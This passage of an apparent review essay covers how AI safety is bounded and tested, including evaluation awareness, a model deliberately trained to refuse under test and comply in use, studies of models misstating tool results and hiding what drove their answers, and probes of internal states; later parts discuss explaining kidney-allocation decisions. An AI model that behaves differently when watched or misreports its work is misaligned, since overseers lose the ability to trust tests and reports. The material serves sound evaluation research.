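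(nR + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Conformal risk control accepts nine wrong actions in 1,000, while the method of Thomas and colleagues allowed only four, because conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. Its 1% limit applies to the average over all the samples the designers might have drawn. In nearly half of those samples, the chosen threshold could give a true rate above 1%, offset by lower rates in the others. For a rate of one in a million, a record of 999,999 cases with no wrong actions would be enough, a third of what the rule of three requires. A hospital that calibrates many programs might accept that average, but a company that calibrates one program and then releases it to a billion people has less reason to, since it draws only one sample.

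Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and used it, among other things, to limit how much of a polyp a program misses in medical images, where more caution means marking more of the image. The method requires that more caution never increases the loss. For the hospital, this means that a referral must be harmless, but it isn't if a patient in pain has to wait for a busy doctor. The designers can also meet any target by referring every case, so the result is informative only together with the share of cases the program still handles itself.

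### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

All of these methods record a case as a success or a failure, or at most as a measured loss. Testers can learn more from a language model because its answers are partly random. A query that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one in 1 of 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure the chance of a harmful answer for every query in a test set and extrapolate from the riskiest queries. They can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

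Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues transform the data so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fit the line to the ten riskiest queries. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples.

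Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the chance that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would get a harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual chance 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries. They also asked a model multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown, under thousands of different instructions. On individual questions, the forecast of the highest chance of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act.

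A developer could use these forecasts to find a problem before release, but could not use them as a bound. They come with no confidence level, and a tenfold underestimate would mean 12,000 wrong acts a week instead of 1,200. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations only up to a factor of 1,000, while going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion means a factor of a million. They expect the pattern to hold that far, but checking it would take the billion queries that the method is meant to avoid.

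Harm may also come from queries other than the riskiest ones. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. Both forecasts assume that the queries people send after release come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers who see one kind of query fail will try another.

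## When test cases differ from the cases met in use

Every statistical bound described so far assumes that the tester draws cases from the same source as the cases the system will handle in use. This is often false for AI systems, because testers usually write their own cases or pick hard ones, while users send whatever they like, and what they send changes over time.

### How much a shift can raise the error rate

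If only the mix of cases changes and the system's conduct in each case stays the same, there is a simple correction based on the total variation distance between the mix in the test and the mix in use. This distance is the sum of the increases in share for every kind of case that is more common in use than in the test. For example, if children make up 10% of the patients in a hospital program's test but 15% of the patients it later treats, and no other group's share grows, the distance is 5%.

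Write p(x) and q(x) for the share of case x in the test and in use, and w(x) for the chance that the system acts wrongly in that case. Then

error in use − error in the test = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] w(x).

Cases that are rarer in use than in testing add nothing to the sum, and w(x) is never more than 1, so the sum is at most the total variation distance. If that distance is 5%, a program that errs in 0.1% of test cases can err in up to 5.1% of real cases.

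The program comes near that limit only if it is wrong in almost all of the extra cases. This could happen if they are patients with a new disease, but not if they are children like those in the test. Even if every test error involved a child, the program was wrong about only 1% of the children, so raising their share to 15% would bring the overall error rate to 0.15%. In general, if no kind of case is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the error rate can't grow by more than a factor of k.

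Nobody can calculate the distance between test cases and real ones for a language model, because almost every conversation is unique and the share of each is unknown. But a tester can show that the distance is large. If a detector flags 60% of test cases and 20% of real ones, the distance is at least 40%.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had the language model GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of records from each type of standard test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The distance between these tests and real use is therefore more than 93%. If the error rate in the test is 0.1%, correcting for this distance gives an upper bound of more than 93% on the error rate in use, which is too high to be useful.

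### Why the cases change

Williams and colleagues note that new applications, world events, new tools and seasonal habits create new kinds of situation after release. In their records of ChatGPT conversations, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions. People who search for failures also make the cases a system handles worst more common. Testers can find some of these failures first, but they can't show that none remain.

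The assumption also fails if a system behaves differently when it sees signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what a test can establish about such a system.

### What a finite test can identify

In Santos-Grueiro's set-up, a history is a sequence of inputs and the system's responses to them. A test can produce only a finite set of histories. A hypothesis about the system specifies how the system would respond after any history, whether or not the test produces that history, given whatever other information z the system has about its situation.

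He defines a system as evaluation-aware if its responses depend on some variable z that carries information about the test, which he writes as I(Z; E) > 0. The system doesn't need a concept of testing to qualify. A model that does better on exam-style questions because it overfitted to their format would count, and so would one that pursues one goal under test and another in use.

His theorem assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of histories, that the possible systems include some whose responses depend on z, and that two of the possible systems respond identically throughout the test but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the test can't distinguish those two systems. The proof is that if two systems give every response with the same probability throughout the test, they produce every possible set of results with the same probability, so no result favours one over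 the other. A pass therefore shows only that the system belongs to a class whose members all comply under that test.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. In every test layout, visible guardrails surround the bridge. One agent's policy is to avoid the lava everywhere. The other avoids it only where guardrails are dense and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When the guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%. The simple correction would have allowed for this increase, because half of the new cases are of a kind missing from the test, so the second agent's error rate could be as high as about 50%.

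He also built such a system from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. He paired each user prompt with two standing instructions, one for evaluation and one for ordinary use, and trained the model to output a "refuse" label under the first and a "comply" label under the second. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model gave the intended label for every new prompt under both instructions.

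He then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). Santos-Grueiro takes this drop as a measure of how little the test results reveal about which policy the model will follow. But two thirds of the outputs contained no valid label, and these account for about four fifths of the failures. Of the 960 outputs with a valid label, 959 were "refuse", regardless of the instruction. The model had apparently learned to respond to particular words rather than to the idea of being tested.

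The construction proves that a system can pass a test perfectly and follow a different policy outside it. It is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such systems, because Santos-Grueiro trained this one to switch policies. He replies that a little standard training was enough, so a built-in preference for simple solutions does not rule such systems out. His point is fair, but it doesn't show how often a model would learn to switch without anyone training it to.

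### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem is correct, but its third assumption already includes most of its conclusion. The proof doesn't depend on evaluation awareness, because any finite test leaves some histories untried, and two systems could differ on those even if neither responded to signs of testing.

We can estimate how often a system acts wrongly without telling the two systems apart. By the rule of three, if 3,000 independent cases from real use include no wrong action, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%, even though countless different systems could have produced that record. Santos-Grueiro shows that tests can't reveal a fixed inner disposition, but his result doesn't rule out using them to bound behaviour. He says explicitly that he isn't calling tests useless or treating good behaviour as a sign of deception.

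He also proves a result that supports such bounds. Let R stand for whether the system is under test or in use, with equal probability, and let Z be everything the system can observe. Then the total variation distance V between its actions under test and in use satisfies

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)).

If the system's observations carry no information about whether it is being tested (I(Z; R) = 0), it takes each action as often in tests as in use. A system that would misbehave only outside tests then has no signal to trigger the misbehavior.

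The simple correction gives a more practical version if any sign of testing counts as part of the case. The system's conduct in each case is then by definition the same in testing and in use, and evaluation awareness becomes a difference between two mixes of cases. The distance between the mixes is 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the best possible guesser at telling test cases from real ones, given equal numbers of each. If no guesser could be right more than 52.5% of the time, the distance would be at most 5%, and a test error of 0.1% would again limit the error in use to 5.1%.

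In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) extends his bound from actions to harm, limiting the difference in expected harm between testing and use to B√(2 I(Z; R)), where B is the greatest possible harm. The proof compares only how often the system takes each action, so it works only if an action is equally harmful in both settings. A program that approves the same treatment for everyone would violate the bound if the treatment helps the patients in the test and harms those in use.

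### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness in *EvalDetectBench* by asking models directly. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and gave each record to a model with up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was probably part of a benchmark. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

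The reported measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

The choice of records affects the figures and can change the ranking, because every model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than conversations with other models. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but this assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

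Another method is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite Apollo Research, which found such reasoning in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. Williams and colleagues found it in 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's runs in two groups of alignment tests, but in 0.018% of its real conversations.

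These counts are lower limits, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that, except in tests where a user tries to get around the model's restrictions, Beam mentioned being tested about as often on its developers' safety tests as on real prompts. The report notes that Beam not mentioning a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

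It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that stated awareness has little effect on behaviour. But Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts that describe evaluations, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Awareness can therefore make a model look safer than it is. It can also make a model look less safe, because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave badly in a simulation when it detects that its actions have no consequences.

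A gap of 1% may be small when comparing models, but it is ten times an error rate of 0.1%. Results on evaluation awareness are also hard to combine, because they may not concern the same thing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) likewise describes evaluation awareness as several partly related phenomena.

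### Testing on real use

The most direct remedy is to take the test cases from real use. Williams and colleagues start with conversations between users and an earlier model and cut each off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses showing each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is released, they grade a sample of its real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast. They used about 1.3 million conversations that users had with four versions of ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026.

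The main trial concerned GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed its forecasts after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results from real use. Some of the rates, per 100,000 responses, were:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Complying with requests related to violent harm | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
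| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the releases studied, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as hate speech, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts.

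The method was worse at predicting the rates themselves. Williams and colleagues had expected its forecasts to be more accurate than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but on average they weren't. The worst forecast, for the browser trick, was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

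Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This result is encouraging, but it concerns successive versions of one chatbot, and the researchers warn that it does not show what would happen if a new model could do something quite different.

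Replaying real conversations also removed most signs of testing. On all three measures of evaluation awareness the researchers tried, GPT-5.2's rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real ones. A detector can prove that two mixes of conversations are very different but not that they are similar, so a better detector might still find a difference.

Agents are harder to test in this way because their actions depend on files and services that change, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate each tool's responses. They gave this simulator the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A model asked to pick the real record from a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time,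 which is close to chance. When the simulator lacked those aids, the figure was only 11.6%.

The sample leaves out business customers, developers who connect their own software to the model, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A rate for ChatGPT may therefore not hold for them. Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversation records. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

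This sample, like any other, will probably miss very rare failures, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The grades must also be correct. When grading deceptive behaviour, the grader relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which may omit relevant information.

### Evidence from a model's internal states

Santos-Grueiro concludes that testers need to examine what happens inside a system as well as its responses. Two systems that respond identically throughout a test may still compute their responses differently. He does not claim that present tools can provide guarantees.

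Linear probes are the usual tool for checking whether a language model's internal states differ between tests and real use. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers record these numbers for many test prompts and real prompts, then fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for six models. In all of them, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance, so the models' internal states differ at least somewhat between tests and use.

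A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that it affects the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers can weaken or strengthen the signal and run the safety tests again. If wrong actions become more common when the signal is weaker, the model probably did well originally partly because it recognised the test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments where changing such signals altered safety-related behaviour. Changing a model's internal numbers may have other effects too, so the altered model's error rate is not a reliable estimate of the original's rate in use.

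In his second paper, Santos-Grueiro tries to remove the signal through training. He trains a probe to read a cue from the model's last layer, and at the same time trains the model to make the probe fail. In one experiment, the cue was whether a prompt involved a scientist or someone who believes the Earth is flat, and the fault was agreeing with the believer. As he increased the training pressure on Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's accuracy fell to chance at about half the maximum pressure, but the model kept agreeing with the believer until the pressure was nearly at its maximum. In another experiment, the fault disappeared while the probe could still read the cue.

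A failed probe doesn't prove that a model can no longer respond to signs of testing, because another probe or another part of the model might still pick them up. The bound on V requires a limit on everything the system can observe about its situation, not only on what one probe can read.

Probes also require access to a model's internal numbers. Li and colleagues point out that this rules out probes for closed models, which is why their benchmark consists only of questions. Outside testers of closed models must rely on the developer to make such measurements and report them.

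## Whether a system must be able to justify its decisions

A hospital could have excellent evidence that its system rarely acts wrongly and still be unable to tell a patient why she did not get a kidney. An error bound applies to a whole population of cases and does not explain the decision in hers.

### Explanation, justification and rationalisation

Suppose that two systems choose who gets each donated kidney, and reviewers find fault with 2% of each system's choices. One is a points system that gives a patient one point for every year of life that doctors expect the transplant to add, and two for every year on the waiting list. The other is a neural network trained on thousands of past allocations. Both choose Ben over Ana for a kidney. Under the points system, Ana has 18 points because she would gain 10 years and has waited 4. Ben has 20 because he would gain 16 years and has waited 2.

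An explanation of a decision describes what caused it. In the points system, for example, Ben's six extra years of life outweighed Ana's two extra years of waiting. A justification gives the reasons that show the decision to be right or permissible, which here would have to include why a year of waiting should count as much as two years of life. A true explanation can also show that a decision was wrong. If the system had taken five points from everyone in Ana's district, explaining her result would give the hospital grounds to overturn it.

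A rationalisation is a reason given after a decision, though it played no part in making it. Suppose the hospital connects the network to a language model, which reads both files and writes that Ben would gain more years of life, but the network favoured Ben because of the clinic that referred him. The language model's statement is true and may justify choosing Ben, but it does not explain why the network favoured him.

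The hospital can find this out by changing the files. If Ben would gain only 13 years, the points system gives him 17 points and chooses Ana. The network still chooses Ben, and the language model has to give another reason.

### The case for relying on the record

A parent can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, as long as it usually gives the right temperature. Reliabilism, a view in the theory of knowledge, holds more generally that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this view to medical AI. They argue that evidence from outside an algorithm can show that it is reliable, which gives doctors good reason to trust its results without seeing how it reached them.

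They also doubt that transparency gives doctors a better reason to trust a network. Researchers often try to make a network transparent by building a second program that shows, for example, which features of a mole led to a diagnosis of skin cancer. But the second program may ignore relevant variables, so a doctor needs a reason to trust it too. A third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

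This argument doesn't apply to the points system, which anyone can read without a second program. It is also weaker than it looks for networks, because researchers can test the second program. They could alter 1,000 files and check whether the program predicts how the network's choices change. If the program is right about 980 of them, it has the kind of record that Durán and Jongsma say justifies trust.

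Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability is "necessary but not sufficient" to justify what a doctor does. A reliable forecast that Ben would gain 16 years doesn't establish that years of life should decide who gets the kidney. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this difference between justifying a belief and justifying an action. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

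The gap is wider when the system makes the moral choice itself. Doctors can eventually compare a forecast of life expectancy with how long the patient lived, but nothing that happens later can settle who should have received the kidney. The network's record therefore measures only how often reviewers agreed with it.

Shaw and colleagues also want to judge a machine by results, but they argue from the standard applied to humans. People don't have to prove how they came by their morals, so Shaw and colleagues ask only about a machine's behaviour and its moral rules. But people do ask a judge why she refused bail, so holding machines to the human standard would mean asking them to explain their decisions too. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Lima and colleagues in which people expected AI tools to justify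 their moral judgements to the same extent as humans.

### What a good record leaves out

One argument against relying on the record is that decision-makers have a duty to disclose their reasons. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant which features of the application counted most. The applicant can then contest a mistake or learn how to do better next time. Lenders usually choose models simple enough to provide this information.

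In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) think that a duty of disclosure applies in too few cases to support a general objection to opaque systems. Employers, for example, have no legal duty to explain the logic of their hiring decisions. Disclosure may also not be enough. A judge who decides on bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if she discloses it. She owes the defendant "due consideration", a way of deciding that responds properly to the defendant's moral claims on the process.

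A system can have a good record without giving everyone due consideration. In one example, a program predicts reoffending accurately on average and rates a man as dangerous because of his long criminal record. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have removed it. The program can't take such evidence into account, so a judge who simply follows its rating ignores evidence she could easily have considered.

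In another example, a program rates everyone named Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend. If one defendant in 100,000 has that name, a test on 3,000 defendants has only a 3% chance of including one. Someone who could read the program's rules would find the fault without testing the program on anyone with that name.

A program may also use information that decision-makers must ignore. Amazon abandoned a hiring system after discovering that it marked down applicants whose CVs included the word "women's". Deleting gender from the data does not reliably prevent this, because a program can often infer gender from other entries.

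By this argument, the hospital needs to know why the network passed over Ana, whether or not it tells her. Telling her could also help correct mistakes. Suppose she has been waiting for six years, but her file says four. If the hospital shows her how the points system scored her, she can point out the error, and the correct entry gives her 22 points to Ben's 20. The correction comes too late for this kidney, but it would count when the next one is allocated. If the network had passed her over instead, she wouldn't know which entries in her file to check.

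A system that makes the right choice for a bad reason may choose wrongly when conditions change. Perhaps the clinic that referred Ben usually sends healthier patients, who gain more from a transplant. Favouring its patients then works well until the clinic opens a ward for the very ill. Grant and colleagues mention a real CV-screening tool that learned to favour applicants named Jared, presumably because the company that supplied the data once had a star employee with that name. In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) therefore treat interpretability as a debugging tool that helps people correct a system's moral errors and prevent new ones.

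Monitoring would reveal the network's decline, but only after some patients had missed out on kidneys they should have had. Still, Grant and colleagues claim only that decision-makers often have a strong reason to avoid opaque systems, one that other considerations can outweigh. The hospital might reasonably prefer the network if it made half as many wrong choices as the points system.

### The double-standard argument

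Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics of opaque machines ask for more than people can give. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument with two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.

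For the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues point out that intuitions and hunches drive much official decision-making. They quote a researcher who says a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-dressed young person than to an unshaven one. The credit checker may sincerely cite the applicant's finances as the reason, without realising that appearance made the difference.

Zerilli and colleagues do support a legal right to explanations, but they dispute what the explanations should contain. If Mary stays at home on Saturday, she might explain that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires "the intentional stance". One could also explain her choice by how the parts of her brain function (the design stance) or by their physics and chemistry (the physical stance), but nobody expects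 that of Mary or of a judge. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that machines should give the kind of reasons Mary gives.

In 2018, a House of Lords committee called for a "full and satisfactory explanation" from any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life, even if this meant delaying the use of deep neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues criticise the committee on the grounds that people in law, medicine and finance can't explain their own decisions that fully.

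### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have found that people can give confident explanations that are wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

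The stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason for preferring one pair. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found something similar with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave 160 people a paper survey asking how far they agreed with each of 12 moral statements. They then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed that an act was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was permissible. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants failed to notice at least one of the two reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

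People in studies of "moral dumbfounding" seem to have no reasons at all for their moral judgments. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students said this was wrong. An interviewer rebutted their reasons one by one, and many ended up saying they were sure it was wrong but couldn't explain why.

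Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) challenged this interpretation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. Participants tended not to believe that the siblings' act was harmless, despite what the story said. Someone who thinks the siblings risked serious harm has a reason to condemn them, even if the interviewer rejects it. Once the researchers allowed for such reasons, very few participants were truly dumbfounded.

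These studies show that people often can't tell when a reason they give is a rationalisation. They don't show how often officials rationalise, because the experimenters designed the situations to produce mistakes. A judge who writes down her reasons has to make them consistent with the evidence and the law, and an appeal court can overturn her decision if they aren't. Such checks limit which decisions she can defend, though they don't reveal what caused her decision.

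### What language models leave out

Rossi said in 2016 that learned systems offered no natural explanation of their decisions. Language models now give reasons when asked, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. But Brophy (2025) points out in *Black Box Deployed* that models often construct their explanations after the decision, and that these explanations may not reflect how the decision was reached.

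In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

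Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The OpenAI study of replayed ChatGPT conversations counted answers that contradicted a model's own reasoning, but that count doesn't show how often the reasoning left out what drove the answer.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. Investigators learned from it that many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had not simply misunderstood their task. Finding a fault in the reasoning is more informative than finding none, because a model can be influenced by something it never mentions.

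Brophy suggests treating justification as a performance that the public can assess, rather than asking whether a language model's reasons caused its decision. Under his proposal, the model should act in line with accepted moral norms and give intelligible, well-grounded reasons for what it does. This would at least give Ana something to dispute. But a fluent model could probably justify choosing her instead of Ben equally well, much as the participants in the moral survey argued for views they had not stated. If it can defend either choice equally well, its defence of one is not evidence that the choice was right.

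Brophy's proposal would work better if a model had to apply the reasons it gave in one case to other cases. If its stated reason for choosing Ben is that he would gain six more years, the hospital can check whether it chooses the same way between other patients with the same difference. Reasons that correctly predict a system's choices are useful even if nobody knows exactly how the system computed them.

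### Whether equal opacity would settle the matter

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, point out a similar condition in Dennett's theory, which lets us attribute a belief to a system only if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. A plausible story about Ben's life expectancy is therefore not an intentional-stance explanation if the network would have chosen him anyway. They doubt that such explanations are always available for AI systems. If these explanations are sometimes unavailable, even the standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose would rule out some opaque machines.

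Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that machines sometimes need design explanations. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. Its stability system relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned and sent the wrong angle. From the intentional stance, the system pushed the nose down because it "believed" that the plane was pitching up. That explanation is accurate but doesn't help engineers much, because they need to know that a single faulty sensor could produce the belief.

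Human behavior sometimes needs a design explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear at strangers, we explain the swearing by the disorder, not by a desire to insult them. But Günther and Kasirzadeh think we can give design explanations for algorithms more often than for people, because we know more about how algorithms work and can change them more easily. Zerilli and colleagues agree that there is reason to make any decision as transparent as is reasonably feasible. If more transparency is feasible for machines, by default we should require more of it from them. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that our control over a machine's design makes us more responsible for its decisions than for other people's.

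The example fits ordinary software better than neural networks. Engineers can trace a faulty sensor's signal through rules that someone wrote, but knowing every number in a network doesn't reveal why it chose Ben. Networks are easier to test than people, though. Chen and colleagues could give a model the same question twice, with and without the hint, and the model had no memory of the first attempt. No researcher can do that with a judge. So even if machines rationalise as often as people do, their rationalisations are easier to detect, which counts against the first premise.

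The second premise is also doubtful. Grant and colleagues concede that people may be as opaque as machines, but they propose a third option, a model that people can read. They cite research in which even simple linear models often predict better than human experts, and readable models often do about as well as opaque ones. If the points system chooses as well as the network and the doctors, the doctors' opacity does not justify using the network.

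This reply works for decisions that depend on a few recorded facts, such as who should get a loan or a kidney. It doesn't work for an assistant that talks to the public, because nobody can write a points system that does the same job. The choice there is between opaque machines and opaque people, so the other reasons for holding machines to a higher standard, such as the scale on which they act, matter more.

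### Copying people's choices but not their reasons

A readable model may still make decisions that nobody would defend. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public between January and July 2024 about who should get a kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients described by six features, including years of life gained, years on the waiting list and number of dependents. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone, and participants disagreed on both, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one pair and 12 choosing patient A in the other.

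Participants also differed in how they reached their choices. Ten transformed a feature before using it, for example by applying a threshold. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because they thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Some considered waiting time only if it was at least five years, having learned that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. Others made the importance of one feature depend on another, for example by counting children only if they were young.

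Many AI models of moral judgement are linear, which means they multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. Such a model can match a person's choices without matching the person's reasons. Suppose a person gives a patient one point for each year of life gained and five points for having any dependents, while a linear model gives one point per year and five points per dependent. The two always agree if no patient in the test has more than one dependent. But they disagree when one patient would gain 15 years and has one dependent, and another would gain 8 years and has three. The person scores these patients 20 and 13 and chooses the first, while the model scores them 20 and 23 and chooses the second.

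Anyone can read this model's rule, and its explanation is true, but the person would defend a different rule. Keswani and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not by itself make a model decide as people do. They did not train or test a model, so their study does not show how often such disagreements occur.

The interviews also depend on participants' accounts of their own thinking, which the experiments on stockings and surveys give reason to doubt. Most participants said that weighing the features described their method well, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones. Many confused the method they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. This confusion is a problem for a psychologist studying what caused their choices, but it matters less to a hospital that wants a justifiable rule, because the method people would recommend may be a better guide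 than the one they used.

Asking participants for reasons sometimes changed their answers. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while discussing it, two of them when the interviewer asked why dependents were important. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and some said more information might change their minds. A model trained on the participants' first answers would have copied opinions some of them gave up when they had to defend them.

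Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted hospitals to use it cautiously and with substantial human oversight. Several said a human should make the final decision. A doctor who sees only that the system chose Ben over Ana must either accept the choice or review both patients' files from the start. If she also sees that Ana got eight points for four years of waiting, she can check the four years by asking Ana when she joined the list.

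## Comparing machines with people

A hospital that leaves the final choice to a doctor assumes that she chooses at least as well as the AI system. Shaw and colleagues make a similar comparison when they ask only that a machine do as well as a person. Nobody can check such a claim until someone specifies the person, the role and the measure of performance.

Suppose a driving system has one injury crash per million miles on city streets. The average driver there has two, sober and attentive drivers have 1.2, and driving examiners have 0.8. The system is safer than the average driver and the attentive one, but less safe than an examiner. The ranking might change in heavy snow, or if we counted speeding violations instead of crashes. Whether the system "drives as well as a human" therefore depends on which drivers, conditions and measure we use.

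### Five people to compare a machine with

The average person is the easiest human benchmark to find data on. Waymo compares its taxis with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk or distracted, because it wants to know how its cars change current road safety. For moral decisions, the equivalent benchmark is the average answer to a survey such as the Moral Machine.

A machine can be held to the standard of a careful and competent person, meaning someone who does the job the way we expect from a person who takes it seriously. British law and draft United Nations rules both use this standard for self-driving vehicles.

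Trained professionals set a higher standard. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's Department for Transport, describes a Dutch plan under which the country's vehicle authority would compare lane-keeping systems with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers, who also drive for work, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

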